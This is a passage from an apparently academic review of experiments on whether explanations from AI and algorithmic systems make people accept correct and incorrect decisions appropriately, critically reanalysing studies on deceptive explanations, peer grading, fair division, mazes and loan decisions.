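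An explanation's logical validity mattered in some cases. The researchers classed an explanation as invalid if the verdict would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. When the AI called a false headline true, people's average belief was about 2.58 with a valid explanation and 2.35 with an invalid one, which was roughly the same as with a wrong label alone (interaction *p* = 0.02). When the AI called a true headline false, invalid explanations were about as persuasive as valid ones.

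This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the argument either. Each of the 28 headlines had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were about different headlines, and some headlines may have been easier to believe than others. Comparing valid and invalid explanations of the same headline would be a better test.

Danry and colleagues report that, for false headlines, people who think they know a subject may be more susceptible to deceptive explanations (*p* = 0.02), but the coefficients support a milder reading. When people saw only a wrong label, those who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher believed false headlines 0.16 points less. When an explanation was added, the difference was only 0.05 points. The explanation therefore removed most of the small advantage associated with feeling knowledgeable, but did not reverse it. People rated their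 knowledge after seeing the AI's verdict, so the explanation may have influenced that rating too.

In a parallel experiment, 610 people judged trivia statements instead of headlines. Wrong labels alone moved beliefs by 1.19 points for false statements and 1.38 for true ones, more than they had for headlines, and explanations had no detectable additional effect. Perhaps people knew so little about the answers that the label was enough to sway them.

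All of these ratings measure belief in headlines, not acceptance of a decision. The raters didn't have to act on the headlines, and no decision about them, such as a loan denial, depended on one.

### Mistakes a reader can catch

The task in Kim and colleagues' study was closer to a decision, because people had to submit their own answers. Each of 308 Americans answered eight questions after seeing a fictitious AI called Theta respond to them. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. When responses had no links to sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%.

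People agreed with the wrong answers more often than with the right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The acceptance gap was therefore negative, at −11 points without an explanation and −4.6 with one. This improvement of about 6 points could be due to chance, and people also accepted more wrong answers when they were given an explanation. Schoeffer and Kuehl's stricter criterion guards against this situation.

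People rated the quality of Theta's explanations almost the same whether its answers were right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). They also felt more confident in their own answers after reading an explanation, whether or not Theta was right.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't (*p* = 0.002). As with the headlines, this compares different questions, and three is a small number. Still, several participants said they rejected the answer about Brazil because of the figures, so at least some people read the explanation closely enough to use it.

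A reader who can check an argument may even do better with an explanation on both right and wrong advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports such a result for questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test:

| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
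| Prediction with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

This is the opposite of what happens when a persuasive text raises acceptance of everything. It is probably because a logic question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of the explanation against the question. That fits Fok and Weld's argument about checkable explanations. In contrast, Kim and colleagues' participants could not work out the share of water in human skin by reasoning alone. But even with the language model's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong predictions.

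### When nobody can tell

Many automated decisions resemble the question about skin more than the logic test. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) chose tasks where people would struggle to judge the answer. The 162 participants predicted whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day somewhere in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. Each person made eight predictions, saw what a system called SAL3 had predicted and could then change their own.

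SAL3 picked its answers at random, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right exactly half the time. It also gave some participants reasons for its answers. One explanation was that a woman had a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values for the "most influential features" did too. The percentage was calculated from the data but had played no part in the prediction. The explanation also left out the number of similar people, which could have been as few as 22, with 19 at low risk. If the similar cases didn't support the prediction well enough, SAL3 wrote a counterfactual explanation instead.

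When SAL3 disagreed with people, the odds that they switched to its answer were 2.18 times as high with explanations as without (*p* = 0.039), though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). People who had no confidence in their first answer switched about 87% of the time with an explanation and 71% without one. Confident people seldom switched, with or without an explanation (14% and 10%). The explanations also made people more confident in their final answers and more likely to agree that they trusted the system.

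Sadeghi and colleagues don't report separately how often people switched to right and to wrong answers, so the difference between the two rates is unknown. But SAL3's answers were guesses, and its explanations didn't indicate which ones were right. The extra acceptance was therefore unjustified, even when the answer happened to be right.

Spillner and colleagues' bogus explanations for Eurovision songs had no such effect. SAL3's explanations cited figures about similar cases, which may have seemed like better evidence than a line of lyrics. The Eurovision study was also smaller and could have missed an effect.

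A simple program wrote SAL3's explanations by filling in a template, so explanations can evidently gain unearned acceptance without a language model's polished prose. None of the experiments described here varied polish alone to test whether it adds anything. Marusich and colleagues' three styles were about equally easy to read, as were Danry and colleagues' honest and deceptive texts. Ease of reading is therefore unlikely to explain the differences in those texts' effects, but comparing some text with no text can't separate the effect of smooth writing from that of the reasons it contains.

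Outside the laboratory, people often encounter claims they can't easily check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. They searched the chatbots' messages for phrases that appeal to research, experts or another outside authority, and found them in 31.9% of messages, while only 1.33% contained a web address. A small check suggested that about a third of the detected phrases were false alarms, but messages with such appeals would still outnumber those with web addresses by about 16 to 1.

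Users asked for evidence or disputed the claim in 28.7% of these exchanges. When the chatbot had expressed uncertainty, they were slightly more inclined to ask for evidence, by about 10% relative to carrying on. This association is weak compared with the strong effect of "I am not sure" on people's estimates in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. But the two measures differ, since a user can doubt an answer without saying so. Biswas and Lin did not record which answers were wrong, so their data can't show whether the users who carried on should have stopped to check.

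## When does telling people more lower their trust?

To show that disclosure can also lower trust, researchers usually cite a grading experiment in René Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016). Its participants were the people being graded, and their course certificates depended on the grades.

The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. The instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, which calmed the students. They became upset again when the instructor announced the original and corrected grades together.

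In the experiment, learners on an online course marked their own essays and one another's. Kizilcec analysed 103 of the 120 who took part, leaving out those who hadn't marked their own essay or had submitted it too late. An algorithm combined the marks from each learner's peers and adjusted them for harsh, lenient or unreliable markers. Each learner then got the adjusted grade with one of three notices, chosen at random:

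- 39 learners read a single sentence, which described the grade as the one they had received from their peers.
- 34 read an account of the procedure, which explained that a statistical method had adjusted the grade for their peers' bias and accuracy.
- 30 read the same account and also saw each peer's raw grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

Kizilcec counted a learner's expectations as violated if the grade they had given themselves was more than two points above their final grade. The trust score, from 0 to 6, averaged four answers: how well learners understood the grading, how fair they found it, how accurate they found it, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly.

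| Notice | Trust, graded lower than expected | Trust, other learners | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
| Procedure and raw grades | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

The effect of the notice depended on whether the grade disappointed the learner (*p* = 0.035). Kizilcec concluded that explaining the procedure restored disappointed learners' trust, but that the extra information then reduced it.

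### What the popular summary leaves out

Other researchers often cite this result in shortened form. *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (2023), for example, cites it as showing that trust fell with increasing transparency "after a certain point". But across all learners, the notices made no detectable difference to trust (*p* = 0.42). The published figures imply average trust scores of about 3.6, 3.7 and 3.4.

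Disappointed learners who saw the raw grades also trusted the system about as much as those who read only one sentence. The difference between 3.02 and 2.77 could easily be due to chance. The raw grades seem to have cancelled the benefit of the procedural account, but there is no good evidence that they reduced trust below the level of learners who read only one sentence.

The difference in trust between disappointed and satisfied learners vanished at the middle level partly because satisfied learners trusted the system less there. Of the 1.18-point reduction, 0.70 came from higher trust among disappointed learners and 0.48 from lower trust among satisfied ones. The drop among satisfied learners could be due to chance, and Kizilcec treats them as unaffected. If the drop was real, the cause may be that the one-sentence notice was misleading, since everyone's grade had been through the algorithm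 and wasn't simply the one their peers had given. Learners who read about the procedure found this out, and some who were happy with their grade may not have liked it.

The groups were small. Kizilcec's test statistics imply that about 21 disappointed learners read the one sentence and about 14 saw the raw grades. If half of the learners given only the procedural account were disappointed, the rise in trust from 3.02 with one sentence to 3.72 with the procedural account would have a *p* of about 0.07, and the fall to 2.77 with raw grades a *p* of about 0.03. But a finer measure of disappointment supports the overall pattern. Among learners who read one sentence or saw raw grades, trust was lower the further the grade fell below the learner's own estimate (correlations of −0.59 and −0.55). Among those given only the procedural account, trust was unrelated to this shortfall.

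The procedural account also presented the adjustment as fair, telling learners that it corrected for bias and for easy or harsh graders. Kizilcec suggests that such a description may be necessary to get a good response. Learners may have responded to this fair purpose, like the customers whose purchases the e-commerce platform blocked for their own "well-being". Probably few of them could judge the method, which the notice called an "expectation maximization algorithm".

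Finally, the trust score included how well people felt they understood the grading. Learners who saw the raw grades felt they understood it less than those who read only about the procedure, which would lower their score even if they found the grading just as fair. This can't explain the whole fall of 0.95 points, because understanding was only one of four questions. Answers to it would have had to drop by an average of 3.8 points on a five-point scale.

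### Were the grades right?

Kizilcec never tested whether the grades were right. The study compared each grade only with the one the learner gave her own essay, so a learner could be disappointed because the grade was too low or because she had overrated her essay, and both probably happened. Kizilcec cites earlier research on another online course, in which 66% of median peer grades were within 10% of the instructor's grade and the rest were further off. Algorithms like the one in this experiment make peer grades more accurate, but not perfect.

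The experiment can't show whether the rise or the fall in trust was a mistake. Suppose a learner gives herself 15 and gets 11, and the raw grades show that her peers gave her 16, 15 and 2. She has good reason to doubt the result, and her lower trust may mean that she has detected an error. Another learner also gives herself 15 and gets 11, but her peers gave her 10, 11 and 15. If she fixes on the 15 and decides that the other two grades were unfair, she has much less reason to lose trust. The experiment would record the same loss of trust for both learners.

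Kizilcec suggests that the raw grades confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing outcome. Some learners may also have noticed errors in their grades. Trust was higher among disappointed learners who read only about the procedure, but that explanation could have reassured people with correct grades or people with wrong ones.

Satisfied learners may also have had wrong grades without noticing, since people have little reason to check a grade they hoped for. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Li, Hsu and colleagues in which an automatic grader was programmed to make mistakes. Students were less likely to notice a mistake when the grader had marked their wrong answer as right, and they learned less as a result.

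### When people know the right answer

An experiment on emotion-reading software comes closer to testing errors, because its participants knew what they felt. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a working version of the E-meter, the gauge that had moved at random in the earlier pilot study. The new version estimated how positive or negative a text was by adding up scores for its words. Forty-one people wrote about an emotional experience while watching the gauge. Some also saw each word coloured according to its score.

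Afterwards, participants rated their own text and the gauge's reading of it on the same seven-point scale. The difference between the two ratings, *v*, measures how far the gauge was off. If *c* is 1 for people who saw the colours and 0 for the others, the researchers' model predicts how accurate people would judge the system, again out of 7:

perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74*v* − 1.41*c* + 1.06*vc*

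The colours lowered perceived accuracy from 6.99 to 5.59 when the gauge matched the writer's own rating, and raised it from 1.78 to 3.55 when the gauge was off by three points. Without colours, perceived accuracy fell closely in line with the size of the gauge's error (a correlation of −0.90), but with colours the relationship was weak (−0.18).

So the fuller disclosure lowered trust in right readings and raised it in wrong ones. This resembles a narrowing of the acceptance gap, but in ratings rather than acceptance. In a shorter paper about the same experiment, *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), Springer and Whittaker count the higher ratings for wrong readings as a benefit. They suggest that a system should explain itself when it detects that it has violated a user's expectations. For a system like the E-meter, this would raise people's opinion of it just after it made a mistake.

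The lower ratings for correct readings were partly deserved, because the colours exposed real faults in the method. One person wrote "I was not thrilled", and the system counted "thrilled" as very positive. Another had bad experiences of family and saw the word "family" marked in green. Anyone who notices such faults has good reason to doubt the system's next reading, even if the current one is correct and doesn't itself deserve a lower rating.

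The experiment was small, and a wrong reading had no consequences for the writer.

### Seeing what others got

A person who sees only her own result may not know that it is unfair. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, asked 71 people in 23 groups to divide snacks and drinks, which they could keep. Each person spread points over the items to show how much they wanted them, and an algorithm from the website Spliddit allocated the items. Participants rated the fairness of the result, then rated it again after reading how the algorithm worked and seeing a table of everyone's points and items.

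In interviews, people said that the explanation of the rules did not by itself make the result seem fair. The table had a large effect, making the result seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Some had felt sorry for another member of the group until they saw from the table that he had wanted the items he got. Others had assumed that everyone was as lucky as they were, and learned from the table that this wasn't so. One participant thought the division was fair between herself and a second person but unfair to another member, whose items were worth only about a third as many points. Some people who had got more than others also lowered their ratings, so they weren't just complaining about their own share.

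The algorithm had worked as designed. It selects the division with the highest product of everyone's points, which may not be the most equal one. For example, it would select a division that gives two people 900 and 300 points over one that gives each of them 500, because 900 × 300 is 270,000 and 500 × 500 is 250,000. Someone who thinks equality matters more has learned something true and relevant from the table. Whether the loss of trust is deserved depends on which standard of fairness is right for the case, and the experiment can't show that.

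The table could also lead people to accept the algorithm's results when this was not clearly justified. Some participants who disliked the result blamed the points they or others had entered, although they hadn't known how the algorithm would use those points. Seven participants found it hard to tell their group that they were unhappy because, judging by the numbers, they should have been content. One of them hadn't got what she wanted, but everyone could see that she had received her second choice.

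These findings come mostly from interviews, and Lee and colleagues warn against treating the number of people who raised a point as a measure of how common it is. All participants saw the screens in the same order, and there was no comparison group, so some ratings might have changed anyway.

### Better or worse than promised

In *Does transparency matter when an AI system meets performance expectations?*, Sun, Liao and colleagues (2026) directly varied whether the results matched people's expectations, instead of relying on how people rated themselves. They had 227 single Americans answer questions on a made-up dating site. According to Penn State's *To explain or not?*, the site told participants that it normally found five "Top Picks" for each user, then gave them two, five or ten. Participants got a detailed explanation of the algorithm, a short one or none.

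The paper's abstract reports that detailed explanations raised trust when the site gave more or fewer picks than promised, while short ones worked better when it gave the promised five. According to Penn State's account, however, a simple explanation raised trust among people who got ten. In both accounts, detail raised trust among people who got fewer picks than promised, whereas the disappointed learners in Kizilcec's study trusted the system least when they had the most information. The two results may be compatible, because explaining how an algorithm works, even in detail, is different from showing someone the raw data behind their own result.

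The dating experiment can't show that the extra trust was deserved. The researchers had decided how many picks each person would get, so an explanation that attributed the number to the person's answers would have been false. Each of the nine versions of the site also had only about 25 participants.

Orgill and colleagues also found that general information about a system improved opinions of it. They had an AI system mark exercises by 155 programming students. Of these students, 81 read that the system was about as accurate as human graders and that it judged the overall meaning of an answer. They also saw its past accuracy on each exercise. This group rated the system's accuracy at 0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.59 among the other 74 students (*p* = 0.027).

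This was the only clear difference on nine survey questions. If the questions were independent, chance would produce at least one difference that strong about a fifth of the time. The students were also repeating part of what they had just read, and Kizilcec's learners had similarly read that the adjustment removed bias. The students were no more willing to have the system grade their exams (0.78, 0.84 in the other group).

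### Understanding more without trusting more

Learning how a system works does not necessarily change how much people trust it. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues showed 199 people an algorithm for admitting students to a master's programme. A comparison group saw only a list of the information the algorithm used. The others could look through example applicants or change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed. Some of them also saw a bar chart of how much each detail counted towards the decision.

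People who had both the bar chart and the adjustable details answered 7.5 of 12 questions about the algorithm correctly, while the comparison group answered 4.6. Yet their trust was only 0.05 points higher on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error of about half a point. No version of the explanation had a detectable effect on trust.

Participants' comments suggest why. Some didn't want a machine to make such a decision, however it worked. Others thought a person would make exceptions or let them argue their case. The researchers had hidden the names of three pieces of information to test what people learned about the algorithm, and one participant objected that these "mystery variables" counted for a lot. The result fits Kizilcec's finding of no overall effect, but the experiment did not test what happens after a disappointing outcome, because nobody in it had applied for anything.

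### Less trust, more errors followed

People who use a system's advice can report less trust in it while following more of its wrong advice. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked participants to judge whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then to judge the same tweets again with labels from one of three classifiers. Some participants saw only the labels. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that had mattered most to the classifier or words picked at random.

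The analysis covers 286 people, whose average scores on a trust questionnaire were:

| Classifier's accuracy | No highlighting | Faithful highlighting | Random highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Highlighting words never raised the trust people said they had, and both kinds of highlighting lowered it for the best classifier. That classifier was almost always right, so its labels don't seem to justify the drop. People may have thought the highlighted words were poor reasons for the labels. The students who saw a box around a patch of grass in a picture of a dog thought the same of the grass.

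Faithful highlighting lowered stated trust but apparently made people much easier to mislead. When the best classifier was wrong and people had at first been right, they changed to its wrong label 36% of the time with faithful highlighting, 17% with random highlighting and 6% with none. When it was right and they had at first been wrong, they changed to its label 32% of the time with faithful highlighting and 26% with none.

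That second finding is shaky. The classifier that was right 97% of the time gave each person only about one chance to be misled, and with some 32 people in each group, the difference between 36% and 6% is about ten people. The 76% classifier made three or four mistakes per person, and the rate was 11% to 13% with or without highlighting. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous. Still, a drop in stated trust would not show a company or regulator that people had become more careful.

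### Deserved and undeserved losses

In these experiments, disclosure lowered trust mostly when people saw details of particular outputs, such as a peer's low mark, another person's smaller share or a misread word. General accounts of how a system worked raised trust or left it unchanged. In the admissions experiment, details did not lower trust, perhaps because participants had no result of their own to be surprised by. Among recruiters, surprise at a wrong score did not explain how the charts affected their ratings.

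A loss of trust is deserved if people have learned something that counts against the decision or the system, but not if the new information confused them or they mistook a harmless detail for a fault. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which decisions were right. To check this, instructors in Kizilcec's experiment could also have graded the essays, and learners could have had a chance to appeal.

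Suppose that when learners aren't shown the raw grades, 80% of those with correct grades and 70% of those with wrong grades accept their grades. If showing the raw grades lowers these figures to 75% and 40%, the gap widens from 10 points to 35, and acceptance falls mainly among learners with wrong grades, where it was undeserved. If it instead lowers both figures by 30 points, the gap stays at 10. Learners would challenge more of the wrong grades, but they would be no better at telling which grades to challenge, and many would appeal against correct ones.

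When the right answers are unknown, researchers can vary whether the disclosed information is genuine. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, did this with 4,927 Americans who read AI-generated answers to search queries. Adding references raised trust equally whether the links were valid or invented. Invented links did not justify more trust, and the equal increase suggests that few people checked the links.

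In another part of the experiment, coloured marks showed how certain the AI was of particular passages. The marks lowered trust, especially when they marked only low-certainty passages. They were designed to be independent of the information in the answers, so the drop in trust does not show that people had found the weak passages. Li and Aral conclude that showing either high or low certainty lowers trust, but no group saw only high-certainty marks.

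People may also judge a system better once they learn how often it is right. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why is it so hard for AI to win user trust* describes two experiments in which 800 and 711 people predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from AI. Finding out whether the AI's predictions had been right affected trust more than explanations did, although neither improved people's own predictions much.

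Kizilcec proposes adapting explanations to whether a system has met people's expectations, as do Sun and colleagues. If companies judge the results only by trust, they may end up with soothing explanations, as John-Mathews predicts. Lee and colleagues warn that designers who learn that disclosure makes a system seem less fair could either improve how they treat the people who lose out or show them less.

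## Why do people accept reasons without checking them?

To help applicants and loan officers catch errors, designers need to know why people often accept explanations they could have checked. The research points to four possible reasons. People may trust a system because it gives reasons, without weighing those reasons. They may feel that they understand a decision when they don't. An explanation may give them arguments for a conclusion they had no firm view about. Or checking may not seem worth the effort. Several of these reasons can apply to the same person at once, but they lead to different predictions, which experiments can partly test.

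### Taking reasons as a good sign

The cue account draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) traces the theory to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Fast thinking relies on rules of thumb, and one such rule might be that people who give reasons have usually taken care. A person notices that a system's output comes with an explanation, applies the rule and trusts the output more, without taking in what the explanation says. Slow thinking starts only if something looks wrong or a lot is at stake.

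If the cue account is right, people should accept a decision more often with an empty or unread explanation than with none, at least when stakes are low. The argument and effort accounts don't predict this, because an empty text contains no argument and makes nothing easier to check. In the copier experiment, an empty reason seemed to help with small favours but not large ones, which fits the cue account, but the evidence is thin.

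In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 16 hospital staff do a version of their own job. The participants, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, reviewed a shift plan for a ward of 22 fictitious nurses. Software suggested six changes, such as giving a nurse the day off, and the participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once without reasons and once with a short reason under each suggestion, such as "reduction of overstaffing". Eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

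When the suggestions came with reasons, the median share of viewing time that people spent on the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. In interviews, 11 people described the reasons as meaningful and useful, but questionnaires on trust and ease of use showed no difference. People also accepted almost the same number of suggestions, 4.44 out of six without reasons and 4.50 with them.

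Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the reasons served as a "reassurance cue", which people used instead of checking the plan. The gaze data are weak evidence for this, because a suggestion with a reason takes longer to read, which lowers the plan's share of viewing time even if people study the plan for just as long. Average time on the plan did fall, from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers don't treat the changes in absolute time as reliable.

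A reassuring cue should also have raised acceptance. But the sample of 16 people was too small to reliably detect a difference of half a suggestion, and three of them never noticed the explanations. Another three said they distrusted the system because of the possible consequences of a mistake, a worry that should prompt slow thinking. The researchers didn't plant any bad suggestions, so the study can't show whether people with explanations would have accepted more of them.

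### Feeling that you understand

Someone who can name the parts of a mechanism may believe they know how it works. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it, found that people rated their knowledge of everyday devices lower after trying to explain them. A list of factors could create the same illusion about an algorithm, because the reader may take the list for a full account of how the system decides and see nothing left to check.

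On this account, people who have to use their supposed understanding should become less confident in it and then accept fewer wrong decisions. A test of understanding should have less effect on someone who trusts a system merely because it gives reasons, since that person never relied on understanding it.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, tested the first half of this prediction. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional website and saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. Coloured shading, which represented Shapley values, showed how much each detail had raised or lowered the estimate. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online on their own. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages:

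| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing estimates only | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the test, people predicted the model's output for new applicants. The moderated group got an average of 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66, while guessing would have given about 1.9. In the moderated group, having to write an explanation was enough to lower people's ratings. The online group spent less time on each task, and their ratings fell only when they saw their results.

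Shapley values are part of the difficulty because they give each factor a single number, even when its effect depends on the other factors. One participant remembered that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk. Summaries like this could leave out another factor that mattered, such as gender.

However, the explanations did not create most of the overconfidence. Online participants rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, which added only 0.42 points. Everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show whether even this increase was unjustified. People may have learned something from the shading and still overrated how much they knew.

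Chromik and colleagues also didn't measure whether people who felt they understood the model accepted more of its mistakes. Charts in the recruiting experiment increased both the feeling of understanding and the acceptance of mistakes, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

Explanations can also make people less sure of themselves. In two experiments by von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), experts made predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often, with better results. This happened mainly when the explanation reduced their overconfidence by showing that the AI reasoned differently from them. The experts were judging their skill at the task, not their understanding of the model, so the result doesn't contradict the drop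 that Chromik and colleagues found. But it is evidence against the idea that explanations generally inflate people's confidence in what they know.

### Reasons that fit what people already believe

The argument account assumes that people do read explanations. They see a conclusion and a set of reasons, then judge each reason by how well it fits what they already think. A reason that fits makes the conclusion look better supported, and few people look for reasons against it. The content of an explanation should therefore matter, unlike in the cue account. Explanations should also change what people believe about the subject, not only what they think of the system.

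The fact-checking experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues supports the first prediction, since plausible reasons influenced more people than bad ones did. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) supports the second, with a complication.

In their first study, 607 people played an investment game. In each round, they saw ten traits of a borrower and chose whether to keep or lend ten units of money. If they lent it, they got back double when the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay. Participants made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction, and then decided again about the first ten borrowers without help. Half of the participants also saw bars showing how far each trait had pushed the AI's prediction up or down.

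At the start, people gave most weight to how agreeable a borrower was. The bars showed that agreeableness hardly affected the AI's predictions, and people gave it 45% less weight while the bars were on the screen. Once the bars were gone, they went back to their earlier weighting. People had already suspected that competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, and the bars supported this. This time the change lasted, and in the final round, seeing the bars had more than doubled the weight people gave to competitiveness. Predictions without bars had no detectable lasting effect on any of the weights.

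However, the bars made people follow the AI less. An earlier working paper on the same experiment, *Expl(AI)ned* by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021), reports that people overrode 22.6% of predictions without bars and 27.8% with them. The difference came mostly from very competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that such a borrower would repay, people who saw the bars refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who didn't. The published figures imply that these predictions were nearly all correct, because the share of people who followed them equals the share who made the better choice. Overall, people chose correctly 57.5% of the time with bars and 63.1% without.

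In a feature-importance explanation, some bars show features that counted towards the verdict and others show features that counted against it. These participants rejected the verdict because of a bar that supported their own suspicion. An explanation might therefore lead readers to accept a wrong decision when its reasons match their beliefs, and to reject a right one when they don't.

In the second study, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly by asking 153 German real-estate professionals how much a flat's city, its balcony and the local share of Green voters each added to its price per square metre. Some then saw an AI's price predictions for eight flats, some saw the predictions with explanations in the form of Shapley values in euros, and some got no help. When everyone gave their estimates again, these had changed by an average of about €165 for those who saw only predictions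 or got no help, and €299 for those who saw explanations.

The experts adopted the AI's figures more readily when they already agreed with it about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. For each extra €100 that the AI attributed to a feature, their later estimates were €47 higher if they had agreed with the AI and €30 higher if they had not. Where the experts had been confident beforehand, their estimates were €45 higher with agreement and €15 higher without it. Where they had been unsure, agreement made no clear difference. The contrast between confident and unsure beliefs could be due to chance.

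Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, arguing that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not they liked it. That standard is too strict, because an expert who isn't certain of the system's quality has reason to trust it less when it contradicts something they know well. In the working paper, only people who thought the AI was right at least 75% of the time clearly changed their beliefs to match the bars. But such caution doesn't excuse how people behaved in the investment game, where they became too suspicious of competitive borrowers and made worse decisions.

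### When checking is worth the effort

The fourth account treats acceptance as a choice about effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the cost of checking against what they might gain from it. A simple formula captures the idea. Checking pays when

P(output is wrong) × P(the check reveals it) × gain from correcting it > cost of checking

An explanation helps only if it makes checking easier or more likely to succeed. In many experiments it does neither. For example, adding up the estimated calories of each ingredient in a photographed meal is about as much work as estimating the calories of the whole meal. The account therefore predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance when they make mistakes easy to see, as will a higher reward for accuracy.

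To test this, Vasconcelos and colleagues had people work out which of four possible exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some people, the AI also drew its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed the line could see the mistake.

In the first study, with 340 people, the drawn path clearly reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50. The paper's estimates appear to be in log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were between 2.4 and 16 times as high without the path as with it. The researchers found no clear effect in the easy and medium mazes and conclude that explanations make no difference when a task is easy. But their estimate for easy mazes is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm, so the results don't show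 that the path fails to help in easier mazes.

Making the explanation harder to use removed the benefit. Another group got the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the path drawn, and about as many as people who got no explanation.

At the other extreme, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall. Each person saw three wrong suggestions, about 45 in total, and nobody accepted any of them. The result has little practical use, because a system that could mark its own illegal step could avoid suggesting that exit.

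Overreliance was also lower when correct answers paid more, in a study where 114 people each earned one cent per correct maze in one half and 50 cents in the other. This may be because checking was worth more at the higher rate. By the formula, if a fifth of the suggestions are wrong, perfect checking earns an extra ten cents per maze at the high rate and a fifth of a cent at the low rate. At the study's basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, those gains are worth half a minute of checking and less than a second, respectively.

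People were also willing to pay for easier explanations. In the last study, 76 people chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, for a reward of 100 credits, and solving it with an explanation as well, for a smaller reward. The price of the explanation changed after each choice, to find the point where they had no preference. They gave up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for a written one, and about 17 more for a drawn path in a medium maze than in an easy one.

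The written paths also test the cue account. If people trusted the system more merely because it gave reasons, a long list of directions that few would bother to trace should have increased overreliance. The estimates for hard mazes suggest it did not, since the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 12% lower with the text than without it. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues designed the task to keep trust from affecting the results. They avoided giving the AI a personality, told people they could reject its suggestions, and let them see it make mistakes in practice rounds. A polished letter from a bank might be a stronger cue. They also recruited the group with written paths later, instead of assigning people to groups at random.

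A path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because it proves the answer if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that Shapley values do not necessarily show whether a prediction is right. For example, someone could study a bar chart of these values carefully and still not know whether a loan applicant would have repaid.

### Applicants and officers

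None of these four sets of experiments tested people who were the subject of a real decision, so any account of refused applicants is partly inference.

If the effort account is right, applicants will catch some kinds of error far more often than others. Suppose the bank's letter to Aisha, the refused mortgage applicant, gives her recorded salary. She can spot a wrong figure in seconds, and a successful appeal could get her a house. If the bank used the wrong formula, she would first have to obtain the formula, and the letter may not indicate that there is anything to look for. She could sensibly decide not to investigate and accept the refusal. But people may skip even a quick check. If John-Mathews's participants saw the points table with the wrong total, few seem to have added up the points.

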